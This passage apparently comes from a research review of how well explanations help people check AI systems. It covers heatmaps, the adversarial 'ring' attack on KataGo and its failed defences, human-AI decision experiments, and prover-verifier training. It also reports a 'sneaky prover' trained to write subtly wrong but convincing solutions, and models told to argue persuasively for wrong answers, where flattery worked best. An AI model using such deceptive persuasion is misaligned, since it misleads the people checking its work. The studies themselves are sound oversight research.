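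*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods in this situation and argues that some may be effective after all. A developer still has to notice that an explanation looks wrong, and in Adebayo and colleagues' study, most people who were not warned did not notice enough to reject the model.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a stricter test of understanding. If people understand a model, they should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. Each of the 1,150 participants, recruited online, completed three rounds of studying five photographs with the model's answers and then predicting its answers to seven new ones. Some saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. The table gives the average share of correct predictions for two of the six heatmap methods.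 Saliency, the older of the two, marks the individual pixels to which the model's score is most sensitive.

| Task | No heatmap | Saliency | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a model that relies on the background | 61.6% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 75.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 60.0% | 53.7% |

Heatmaps clearly helped with the huskies. Half of the model's answers in that task were wrong, so participants could not do well by recognizing the animals alone. Heatmaps also helped with the leaves, which the researchers had chosen because laypeople can't tell the two families apart by shape. If the model was usually right about the leaves, participants were also learning something about how to tell the families apart, though the experiment scored them only against the model's answers.

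None of the six methods helped people with the foxes, which is a problem for debugging because this was the only task built around the natural mistakes of an ordinary, accurate network. Colin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed because they show only where the evidence is, which is little use if they highlight the ears of both kinds of fox. They found support for this in that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike, but with only three tasks, it is hard to rule out other differences between them. Their results count against a simpler theory, that the heatmaps failed because they described the model inaccurately, because methods that did better on a standard measure of faithfulness were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less.

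### Teaching people where a language model fails

All of these models are old and small. People debugging a modern language model can read the reasons it writes, but those reasons often leave out what determined the answer, as the earlier examples of planted hints showed. Another approach is to skip the reasons and teach people which kinds of questions the model gets wrong.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined why an earlier attempt at this had failed. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues had a program sort a model's mistakes into groups and describe each one, and then taught the descriptions to users. The users did not answer exam-style questions any better with the model's help afterwards. One possible reason was that the mistakes followed no pattern that anyone could teach. To check, Stringham and colleagues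 defined two measures for a group of questions $G$, where $W$ is the set of questions the model gets wrong and $C$ the set it gets right:

$$\text{coverage}(G) = \frac{|G \cap W|}{|W|}, \qquad \text{error ratio}(G) = \frac{|G \cap W|}{|G \cap C|}$$

Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall in the group. An error ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer for every two right ones, and Stringham and colleagues treated groups at or above this level as worth teaching. They applied the measures to 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill each one needs. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five groups worth teaching, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, with 11.2% of its errors. Both models' errors showed some patterns, but better models may leave people with less to learn because the remaining mistakes are scattered.

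The problem more likely lay in the program that found and described the patterns. The 2023 method's descriptions never averaged more than 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the known patterns. Simply giving GPT-4o a list of a model's mistakes and asking what they had in common often worked better, with averages of up to about 4.5.

Stringham and colleagues also suspected that the earlier study had measured the wrong thing. They asked 20 doctoral students and friends of doctoral students whether they would use GPT-3.5 Turbo for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The participants then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and answered again for the same questions. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting the model's failures, and the average improvement was large by the usual convention (Cohen's d of 0.88, above the threshold of 0.8).

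The improvement was uneven. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios. Participants seem to have matched some questions to descriptions that didn't really apply. The study had no comparison group that saw the questions twice without the teaching, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was already long out of date by 2025. The study therefore shows that people can probably learn a model's weak spots, but not how much they could learn about those of a current model.

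People can learn where a model fails without getting more answers right. If a question has only two possible answers, anyone who knows that the model is wrong also knows the right answer. With four options, three remain, and a person who knows nothing about the subject may do no better than the model. The descriptions are a kind of track record, not an explanation computed from the model alone.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

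Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a serious fault in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, even though it is far stronger than any human player (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The 2016 scheme, however, reserves debugging for models that are much weaker than people.

Go players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned the game by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, which played only against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The attacker looked ahead by using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but could not read the numbers inside the network.

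The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching, and the researchers blocked it with a simple rule. They then trained another attacker, which found a deeper fault. This attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

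This attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched enough to be much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched so much that each move would take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker played Go badly enough that human amateurs could beat it.

No heatmap or other explanation revealed this fault. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo to analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the fault. With a superhuman model, a developer usually can't tell a bad move from a brilliant one, and so can't make the comparison that debugging depends on. The attacker instead used the result of the game, which the rules decide whether or not anyone understands the moves. Once it had found the fault, people could recognize it easily, because KataGo was making mistakes that a human would avoid.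 The researchers looked inside the network only after that, and found a few components that responded very differently to ring-shaped groups.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who co-wrote the paper, studied records of the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and other people later used the strategy against several more.

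Pelrine learned by watching a program play rather than from an explanation. He still clearly surpassed a superhuman model at something, since he could recognize that a ring of stones was in danger when KataGo could not. The skill is narrow because it rests on a fact about KataGo and similar programs. It would not help him against a human opponent, who would save the ring.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, the attacker and the defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer,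 in case the original design was to blame. Every defence failed against a newly trained attacker.

| Defence | Search per move (positions examined) | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

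All four of these attackers used a variant of the ring. Another attacker found a new trick that led the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games when that version's search was reduced to 512 positions per move. The defences did make attacks require more computation and work less reliably. But Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily tell a novice how to defend against the ring, while the programs kept failing after training on many examples of it. The variants look much alike to a human player, so one warning covers them all.

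Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo, described the weakness in a livestream in August 2026. He said people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", with messy, aimless-looking moves that the program follows until it collapses, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He added that this isn't winning by real strength. His remark is not a test of current programs, but a match in July 2026 suggests how hard it is to win by real strength. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with cautious, conventional play after starting each game with a two-stone advantage, as reported in 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Even with that advantage, most experts had expected him to lose.

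## Assisted-decision experiments: checking a model of about human skill

A person and a model that are about equally skilled will often make different mistakes. If the person knew when to overrule the model, the two together could do better than either alone. Many researchers have hoped that explanations would help people know when to do this. To test it, they usually give the same cases to three groups of people. One group decides alone, another sees the model's answers, and the third sees the answers with explanations. Comparing the last two groups shows what the explanations added.

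When a model is much better than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will raise their scores, whether or not they learn anything from its explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, collected earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to help. In one, people working alone could hardly tell fake hotel reviews from real ones (51.1% right). With a model and its explanations they got 74.6% right, but the model alone got 87.0%. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on incomes, loan defaults, nutrition and house prices.

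### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which the model was no better than the people. Their 1,626 participants, recruited online, either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers chose cases so that the model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. Participants who judged reviews earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the model.

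Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was highlighting on the words that LIME picked out as counting most towards the answer. For the LSAT, it was a one- or two-sentence argument written by a researcher.

All the assisted groups achieved complementary performance, but adding explanations made no significant difference on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words.

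These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation of the model's answer did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. The LSAT result is unsurprising, because the researchers had written an argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same confident style. The book reviews were a partial exception. Explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes unaided and so learned to rely on the model less.

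The researchers also tried showing evidence for the opposite answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People then disagreed more often with the low-confidence answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases that a researcher had picked by hand made no significant difference. However, on the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the hand-picked phrases called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

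These results suggest a way to tell whether an explanation helps people check the model's answers or merely persuades them. If it helps, people should accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. If they accept more of both, the explanation is only persuasive.

### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g$ = −0.23).

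People and AI together did better than either alone where people were better than the AI ($g$ = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better ($g$ = −0.54). A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. One experiment they cite used the same design for different tasks, with a model that was 73% accurate on each. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the model. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, so they would have done better to copy it. This is roughly what we would expect from Chen and colleagues' Corollary 2.1, since people know what birds look like but know very little about fake reviews.

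Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference across the 106 experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers might do better to study other things, such as how to divide a task between a person and an AI. But the results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so some explanations may have helped and others harmed.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the numbers from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g$ = −0.35). Only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison.

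This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers call that analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The result also doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors, because scores would also rise if explanations only made people accept more answers from an AI that is usually better than they are.

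### A path through a maze

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the AI's answer is correct.

Their main example is a maze. A model predicts whether a path connects the entrance to the exit, and explains a "yes" by drawing the path. Users can then check whether the path crosses a wall, whereas without it they would have to solve the maze themselves or accept the answer without checking it. They accept the answers they have confirmed and put their effort into the mazes where the path fails. They can therefore do better with the model than without it, even if the model is worse at mazes than they are. Many problems, called NP-complete, are similar in that finding a solution may take impossibly long but checking a proposed one is quick.

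A heatmap or a set of highlighted words usually offers nothing like this. Suppose a model calls a book review positive and highlights "beautifully written". That phrase is in the review and is positive, but the review's next paragraph may say that the plot is a mess. To find out, the user has to read the whole review, which is the original task. Fok and Weld point out that a model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and can also be right for a bad reason. A user who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer, or at best has to solve the problem from scratch.

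Whether an explanation lets people verify an answer depends more on the question than on the type of explanation. If the question is when a treaty was signed, people can verify the answer when the model highlights the sentence in a reliable encyclopedia that gives the date. The maze path can prove that an exit is reachable, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit would hardly help, and the model would need to draw the shortest path to each. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend next year, no explanation would be enough because nobody can verify the answer today.

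Fok and Weld cite a similar finding from the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis, who reported in 1986 that a group of people solving a puzzle needs only one member with the right answer, provided that person can demonstrate it to the others.

Fok and Weld reviewed about 30 experiments and found that explanations led to complementary performance only where they helped people verify the model's answer, as in a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues and some experiments on factual questions. In a few others, including one by Bansal and colleagues, people did as well with just the model's answer and confidence as with an explanation. But Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after they knew the results. This weakens the evidence, because an explanation that helped is easy to describe afterwards as one that people could check, so later experiments are a better test.

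### Heatmaps in a factory and a clinic

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which heatmaps did help. In the first, workers at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects such as a missing component. In the second, 113 American radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for signs of lung lesions. Everyone saw the model's score for each picture, from 0 to 100, and about half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap.

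The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty cases people caught and the share of sound cases they passed.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Model's right answers accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Model's wrong answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

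The factory workers accepted more of the model's right answers and overruled more of its wrong ones, so the heatmaps evidently helped them check the answers. This fits Fok and Weld's theory rather well, though it looks like a counterexample, because the workers also had a photograph of a faultless product. When a heatmap marked a spot, they could compare that spot in the two pictures and see whether a part was missing, without knowing how the model had reached its score.

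The radiologists also accepted more of the right answers, but like Bansal and colleagues' participants, they overruled fewer of the wrong ones. The radiologists caught 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, so their improvement came entirely from the healthy X-rays. The averages imply that they wrongly reported a lesion in about 32% of these without heatmaps and 23% with them. This reduction benefits patients, but it may come from deferring more to a model that rarely raised false alarms. A shadow on an X-ray is also harder to judge than a missing component, even when a heatmap shows where it is.

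The model alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% in the factory and 82.2% on the X-rays, slightly below the groups with heatmaps. However, neither experiment included people working without the model, so we can't be sure those groups did better than they would have without it.

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy for early diabetic retinopathy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did include that comparison. Six ophthalmologists checked photographs of retinas for signs of diabetic damage. The model divides each photograph into small overlapping patches, scores each patch separately for signs of disease and averages the scores. Its explanation was a set of up to 12 boxes around the highest-scoring patches. The boxes are faithful because those patches contributed most to the model's answer.

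| | Alone | With answer and confidence | With boxes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the model's answer. The boxes seem to have helped with mild disease, where there may be only one or two tiny lesions, but not with healthy eyes. A theory of verification would predict this, because an ophthalmologist can look inside a box and recognize a lesion but can't use a box to confirm that the rest of the retina is healthy. With only six readers, the gain from the boxes on mild disease could still be chance (p = 0.13).

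The time saving is clearer, and slightly worrying. With the boxes, the doctors also decided about healthy eyes in 11.2 seconds instead of 16.3. They may have been searching less of the retina outside the boxes and relying on the model to mark anything important. When the model was wrong, the boxes had no detectable effect on accuracy.

There are other reasons for caution. Three of the six ophthalmologists co-wrote the study. The researchers also chose the photographs so that the model would be right on exactly 75% of them, compared with 90.6% of its ordinary test set. The doctors did slightly better than the model on this difficult selection, but on ordinary photographs they might well have been less accurate than the model alone.

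### Trusting a record, trusting an explanation, or checking

A user may trust a model's answer because the model has usually been right before, which requires no explanation. Another user may accept the answer because the explanation gives good reasons for it, but that user has to trust that the explanation is faithful to the model. Someone checking a path through a maze needs neither kind of trust. A path that passes the check is valid even if the model is usually wrong and drew it after guessing the answer. Fok and Weld therefore hold that faithfulness matters little for a single decision.

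The usual definition of appropriate reliance is following a model only when it is right. Fok and Weld object that nobody can tell whether the model was right until the outcome is known. If a person is right 60% of the time and a model is right 99.999% of the time, following the model is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong, but the usual definition counts that as a mistake. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate if the person follows whichever is more likely to be right, their own judgment or the model's, given what the person knows at the time.

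The usual definition also says little about how well people perform. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, sorting pictures into 1,000 categories with a model that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell perfectly when it is right, and otherwise they answer for themselves. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%, so their expected scores are

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55.$$

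Their reliance is equally appropriate, but Blake still gets nearly half the pictures wrong.

A single overall track record can't produce complementary performance, because people can use it only to decide whether to follow the model always or never. They need to know which kinds of cases the model gets wrong. Photographers, for example, learn that a camera's automatic exposure is reliable except in snow. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag tried to teach this in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021). Online workers answered selected questions with a model's help, saw whether they and the model had been right, and wrote a lesson about when to trust it. About half worked out where the model made its errors, and those people then did better with its help.

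Trust in an explanation is harder to justify. Suppose a hospital doesn't know whether to trust a model that reads X-rays, and the developer offers heatmaps as a reason to trust it. The doctors can't see whether a heatmap describes the model correctly, and if they take the developer's word that it does, they are still relying on trust. They could ask for tests of the heatmap method, such as those in which Adebayo and colleagues planted faults in models, but a track record of the model's own answers would be more direct evidence. Heatmaps can still expose a fault that the track record doesn't show, as the readable rule about asthma did. They are much weaker as reassurance, because a heatmap can look sensible without describing the model correctly, and the model's answer can be wrong even when the heatmap is accurate.

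Checking a language model's answer against its explanation is even more circular, since the same model writes both. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. It replied that they were and that he could find them in legal databases, where a search would have given him a check independent of ChatGPT.

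Sarkar argues that a language model's explanation is just more output, because the model has no access to a record of the computation behind its first answer. This describes explanations requested after an answer well, but it is too sweeping for reasoning that a model writes first and needs to reach its answer. Sarkar still thinks a model's explanations can be useful if they prompt people to think critically about an answer.

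### When the model is better than its checker

A person who is bad at mazes can still check an expert's path through one. Computers can check formal proofs, but people have to check most written reasoning by reading it, and a strong model's reasoning may be too long or strange for them to follow.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) shows how ordinary training can cause this. The researchers rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct final answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its answers improved, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Hired checkers, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, became slower and less accurate as training went on.

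The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier. Let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, for a solution $z$ to problem $x$. Ideally, a helpful prover $h$ would always write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier would reject every incorrect solution from any "sneaky" prover $s$ of the same type:

$$\text{completeness: } \mathrm{correct}(x,h(x)) = v(x,h(x)) = 1$$

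$$\text{soundness: } \mathrm{correct}(x,s(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,s(x)) = 0$$

One model played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, with its role set by an instruction. In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The next verifier learned from the new solutions, including the sneaky ones. This worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It worked badly when the verifier was much smaller than that or as large as the prover.

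Over the rounds, the human checkers became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small verifier took part in the training. But they became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, which had fewer and subtler flaws. Kirchner and colleagues warn that their test of sneaky solutions may have been flawed. If the result is right, the training makes an honest model's work easier to check but also produces a model better at deceiving people.

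The method has other limits as a guide to superhuman models. The checkers could presumably have solved the grade-school problems themselves with more time, so their disadvantage came from the 45-second limit. The training also needed the right answers, which people may not have for harder problems. The clearer solutions were less often correct, too. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put their accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

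Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, keeping the same final answer. With small models, the solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translator on 56.9%, while their version of the earlier method got 22.3% right. The translated solution doesn't have to describe how the solver found its answer. That is not a problem on Fok and Weld's view if readers can check the translation, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people can.

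Readers may also miss what a solution leaves out. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning can be coherent from line to line and still skip a crucial step that only a strong model could fill in. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues tested whether people notice such gaps. Each of 800 participants read a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had planted errors in only some of the reasoning.

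| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Most readers missed the gaps even though the question prompted them to look for errors. In a separate check of reasoning from six models, Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common type of error. Readers' trust in the model correlated strongly (0.82) with their agreement with its verdict. When the text used phrases such as "without doubt", readers reported fewer errors but trusted the model just as much. Moral questions are a hard case because readers have no agreed answer to check the reasoning against.

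Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions about science, logic and probability that have right answers. The questions were hard. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, when guessing between the two options would get 50%. Participants answered the questions alone, then discussed five with a language model for up to five minutes each and answered again. For the first four discussions, the researchers told some models always to argue for the right answer and others always to argue for the wrong one. They then measured how often the model persuaded people in the fifth.

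When participants learned the right answer after each discussion, they followed the reliable models 67% of the time and the unreliable ones 21%. Without this feedback, the reliable models persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable ones 48%, which the researchers treat as no real difference. So people could learn from a model's track record, but could not tell from the arguments alone which models were misleading them.

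If people had been able to check the arguments, true claims should have persuaded them more often than false ones. Jones and colleagues found this only when people were already very confident in their own answer, and so presumably knew something about the question. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. People also get the least feedback where a model is far ahead of them, unless events or experiments eventually show who was right.

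Long use of AI may also weaken people's ability to check it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes this argument about people who supervise AI agents. It draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more work an automated system takes over, the less its operators practise the skills they need when it fails. It is a position paper, not an experiment, and much of the evidence it cites on AI agents is recent. It recommends that organisations rotate the people who supervise agents, train them to recognise fatigue and make sure they keep up their skills in the work itself.

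## Teaching experiments: what people can do after the model is taken away

Teaching experiments remove the model and its explanations before the test, so people can't score well just by copying answers. The longest series of these experiments comes from a group around Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and Lun Ai, who wanted to build a system that meets Michie's criterion for ultra-strong machine learning.

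### Measuring what an explanation adds

Muggleton and colleagues measure the explanatory effect $E_{ex}$, which is people's average score after studying a machine's explanations minus the average after studying only examples. They take the two averages from separate groups drawn at random from the same population.

Comparing explanations with examples is a demanding test, because people can learn a lot from examples. Suppose people score 50% before a lesson, 70% after studying examples and 72% after studying explanations. The explanatory effect is 2 points, not 22. The effect also depends on who the people are, since an explanation that helps beginners may do nothing for people who already have the skill. But the measure doesn't show whether the model is better than people at the task, or whether anybody already knew what the explanations teach.

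In all the group's experiments, the machine used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces rules a person can read. People read the rules directly in the first experiment and explanations based on the rules in the later ones. Heatmaps can describe a network inaccurately. Using readable rules avoids this problem, so if people fail to learn, the likely cause is the teaching.

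### Family relations, islands and fruit

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues published the first of these experiments in 2018, using rules about family relations. People who saw the rules a program had learned classified new cases better than people who studied only the examples.

Ai and colleagues then tried noughts and crosses, but found no consistent effect among London undergraduates, German school pupils or online workers. They thought the adults knew the game too well and the explanations overwhelmed the children. So they disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each territory corresponds to a square of the original game, but the winning lines are no longer visible.

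The main analysis covered 58 online workers with middling scores on a first test. They practised on nine positions, choosing between two moves and then seeing which was right. Half of them also saw text and pictures that explained why. On positions that could be won in two moves, people who had seen explanations did better afterwards than those who had not (p = 0.028). On one-move wins, the explanations made no difference. On three-move wins, people did worse after the explanations than before them (p = 0.005).

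Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and following it takes less mental effort than solving the problem without it.

The rule for winning in two moves meets both conditions. A player has a "pair" when they hold two of the three territories needed to win and the third is free. The rule is to make two pairs at once while leaving the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player wins with the other. Counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply. For a one-move win, the player only has to spot the winning territory, so a rule doesn't help much. The rule for three moves contains the whole two-move rule plus conditions on what happens in between, for a total of seven clauses.

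The researchers also put a number on how hard a set of rules is to learn. If there are $m$ templates for a rule, $p$ basic concepts and at most $j$ conditions per rule, then the number of possible sets of $n$ rules is about

$$m^n p^{(1+j)n}.$$

In the Island Game $m$ = 4, $p$ = 2 and $j$ = 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible combinations by 32. Four clauses allow about a million combinations and seven allow about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues assume that learners search through these combinations and learn only part of the strategy when there are too many.

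This account is weaker than it looks. The researchers estimated how many clauses people can handle (two for the online workers, four for a small group of students) from what participants in the same study wrote about their strategies, so the limits were bound to fit the results fairly well. The account also oddly describes someone who has just read a rule as searching for it among billions of others. It is easier to believe a simpler version, in which people remembered parts of the long rule and played worse by following those parts.

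If a rule is too long to learn at once, a teacher can break it into parts. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tried this with merge sort, a standard method for sorting a list. To sort 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, the method first merges neighbours into the ordered pairs 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3. It then merges the first two pairs into 2–4–5–6, and merges that with 1–3 to get 1–2–3–4–5–6. Merging two ordered lists is simple because the smallest remaining item is always at the front of one of them.

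The participants had no background in programming and sorted fruit by weight, using a balance scale. Some learned to merge before learning to sort, and others learned to sort first. In each group, some received explanations of merging based on the program's rules, while others had only examples. Nobody received an explanation of sorting. The score was the rank correlation between a participant's order and the correct one, so a perfect order scored 1 and the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 scored 0.66.

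People who learned merging first were better at sorting, and some rediscovered divide-and-conquer methods, which split a problem into smaller ones. Those who also had the explanations of merging adapted their strategies more effectively. They had therefore used an explanation of one skill to improve at another, rather than just repeating what they had read. But they had not gone beyond the program, which had also learned merge sort.

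### The trial of 2025

In the Island Game and merge-sort experiments, the researchers had written templates by hand to turn the program's rules into English. For a trial reported in 2025, Muggleton and colleagues used language models instead. Two small models described the program's code in plain English, and a larger one, DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combined the descriptions into an explanation. Three models then scored the explanations. After checking for technical errors, the researchers chose from the top-scoring quarter.

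The explanations taught people how to find a fault in an electrical circuit. Each circuit had exactly one broken gate, and the participant chose a point at which to supply extra power. If the bulb lit up, the fault lay before that point, and otherwise it lay elsewhere. The best first test divides the possible faults as evenly as it can. If the smaller group contains a share $p$ of them, the test is expected to yield

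$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit, while one that splits them one and seven yields only 0.54. Participants scored according to the information their chosen test would yield, with the best test available counting as 1.

The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who averaged more than two minutes per problem. Of the remaining 144 people, 40 learned from practice problems with feedback, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by human experts instead. After three lessons about circuits, everyone was given 15 new problems: five about circuits, five about finding a blockage in a system of water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. Halving the possibilities works for all of them, so the pipe and list problems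 tested whether people could transfer what they had learned.

The type of lesson had no significant effect on any of the three tasks (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists). The researchers preregistered this analysis, so its result deserves the most weight.

The explanations may still have helped, because with groups of this size the trial could easily have missed a difference of less than about half a standard deviation. Participants were also told, in a worked example just before the circuit problems, that a good test leaves only two possible faults whatever its result. Anyone who understood that example, including people who had received no explanation in the lessons, had already grasped much of the strategy.

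The researchers then looked at subgroups. Among the 56 people who did well on their first problem, those who had read the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who had studied alone (p = 0.046). They also did better than those who had read the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). This last group did no better than those who had studied alone (p = 0.75).

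The experts' explanations had a similar advantage among strong starters, for lists in those who spent longer reading and for pipes in those who read quickly, though only on the harder problems. The subgroups differ between tasks, and with so many ways to divide 144 people, a few will show a difference by chance. The test problems also came after the lessons, so a good score on the first problem may partly reflect what a person had just learned. Muggleton and colleagues call the subgroup results exploratory, and these results are probably best read as a reason to run another trial.

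For the last lesson, the experts used three sentences to tell the reader to compare the two groups that each test would produce and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The language models' version gives the same advice in roughly 300 words, with four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and an "Optimal Test Finder", and five numbered steps for using them. Muggleton and colleagues think the longer version failed for the same reason as the three-move rule in the Island Game, because understanding it took more mental effort than solving the problem unaided. This doesn't explain why the short explanations helped only the people who were stronger at the start, even though they presumably had less to learn.

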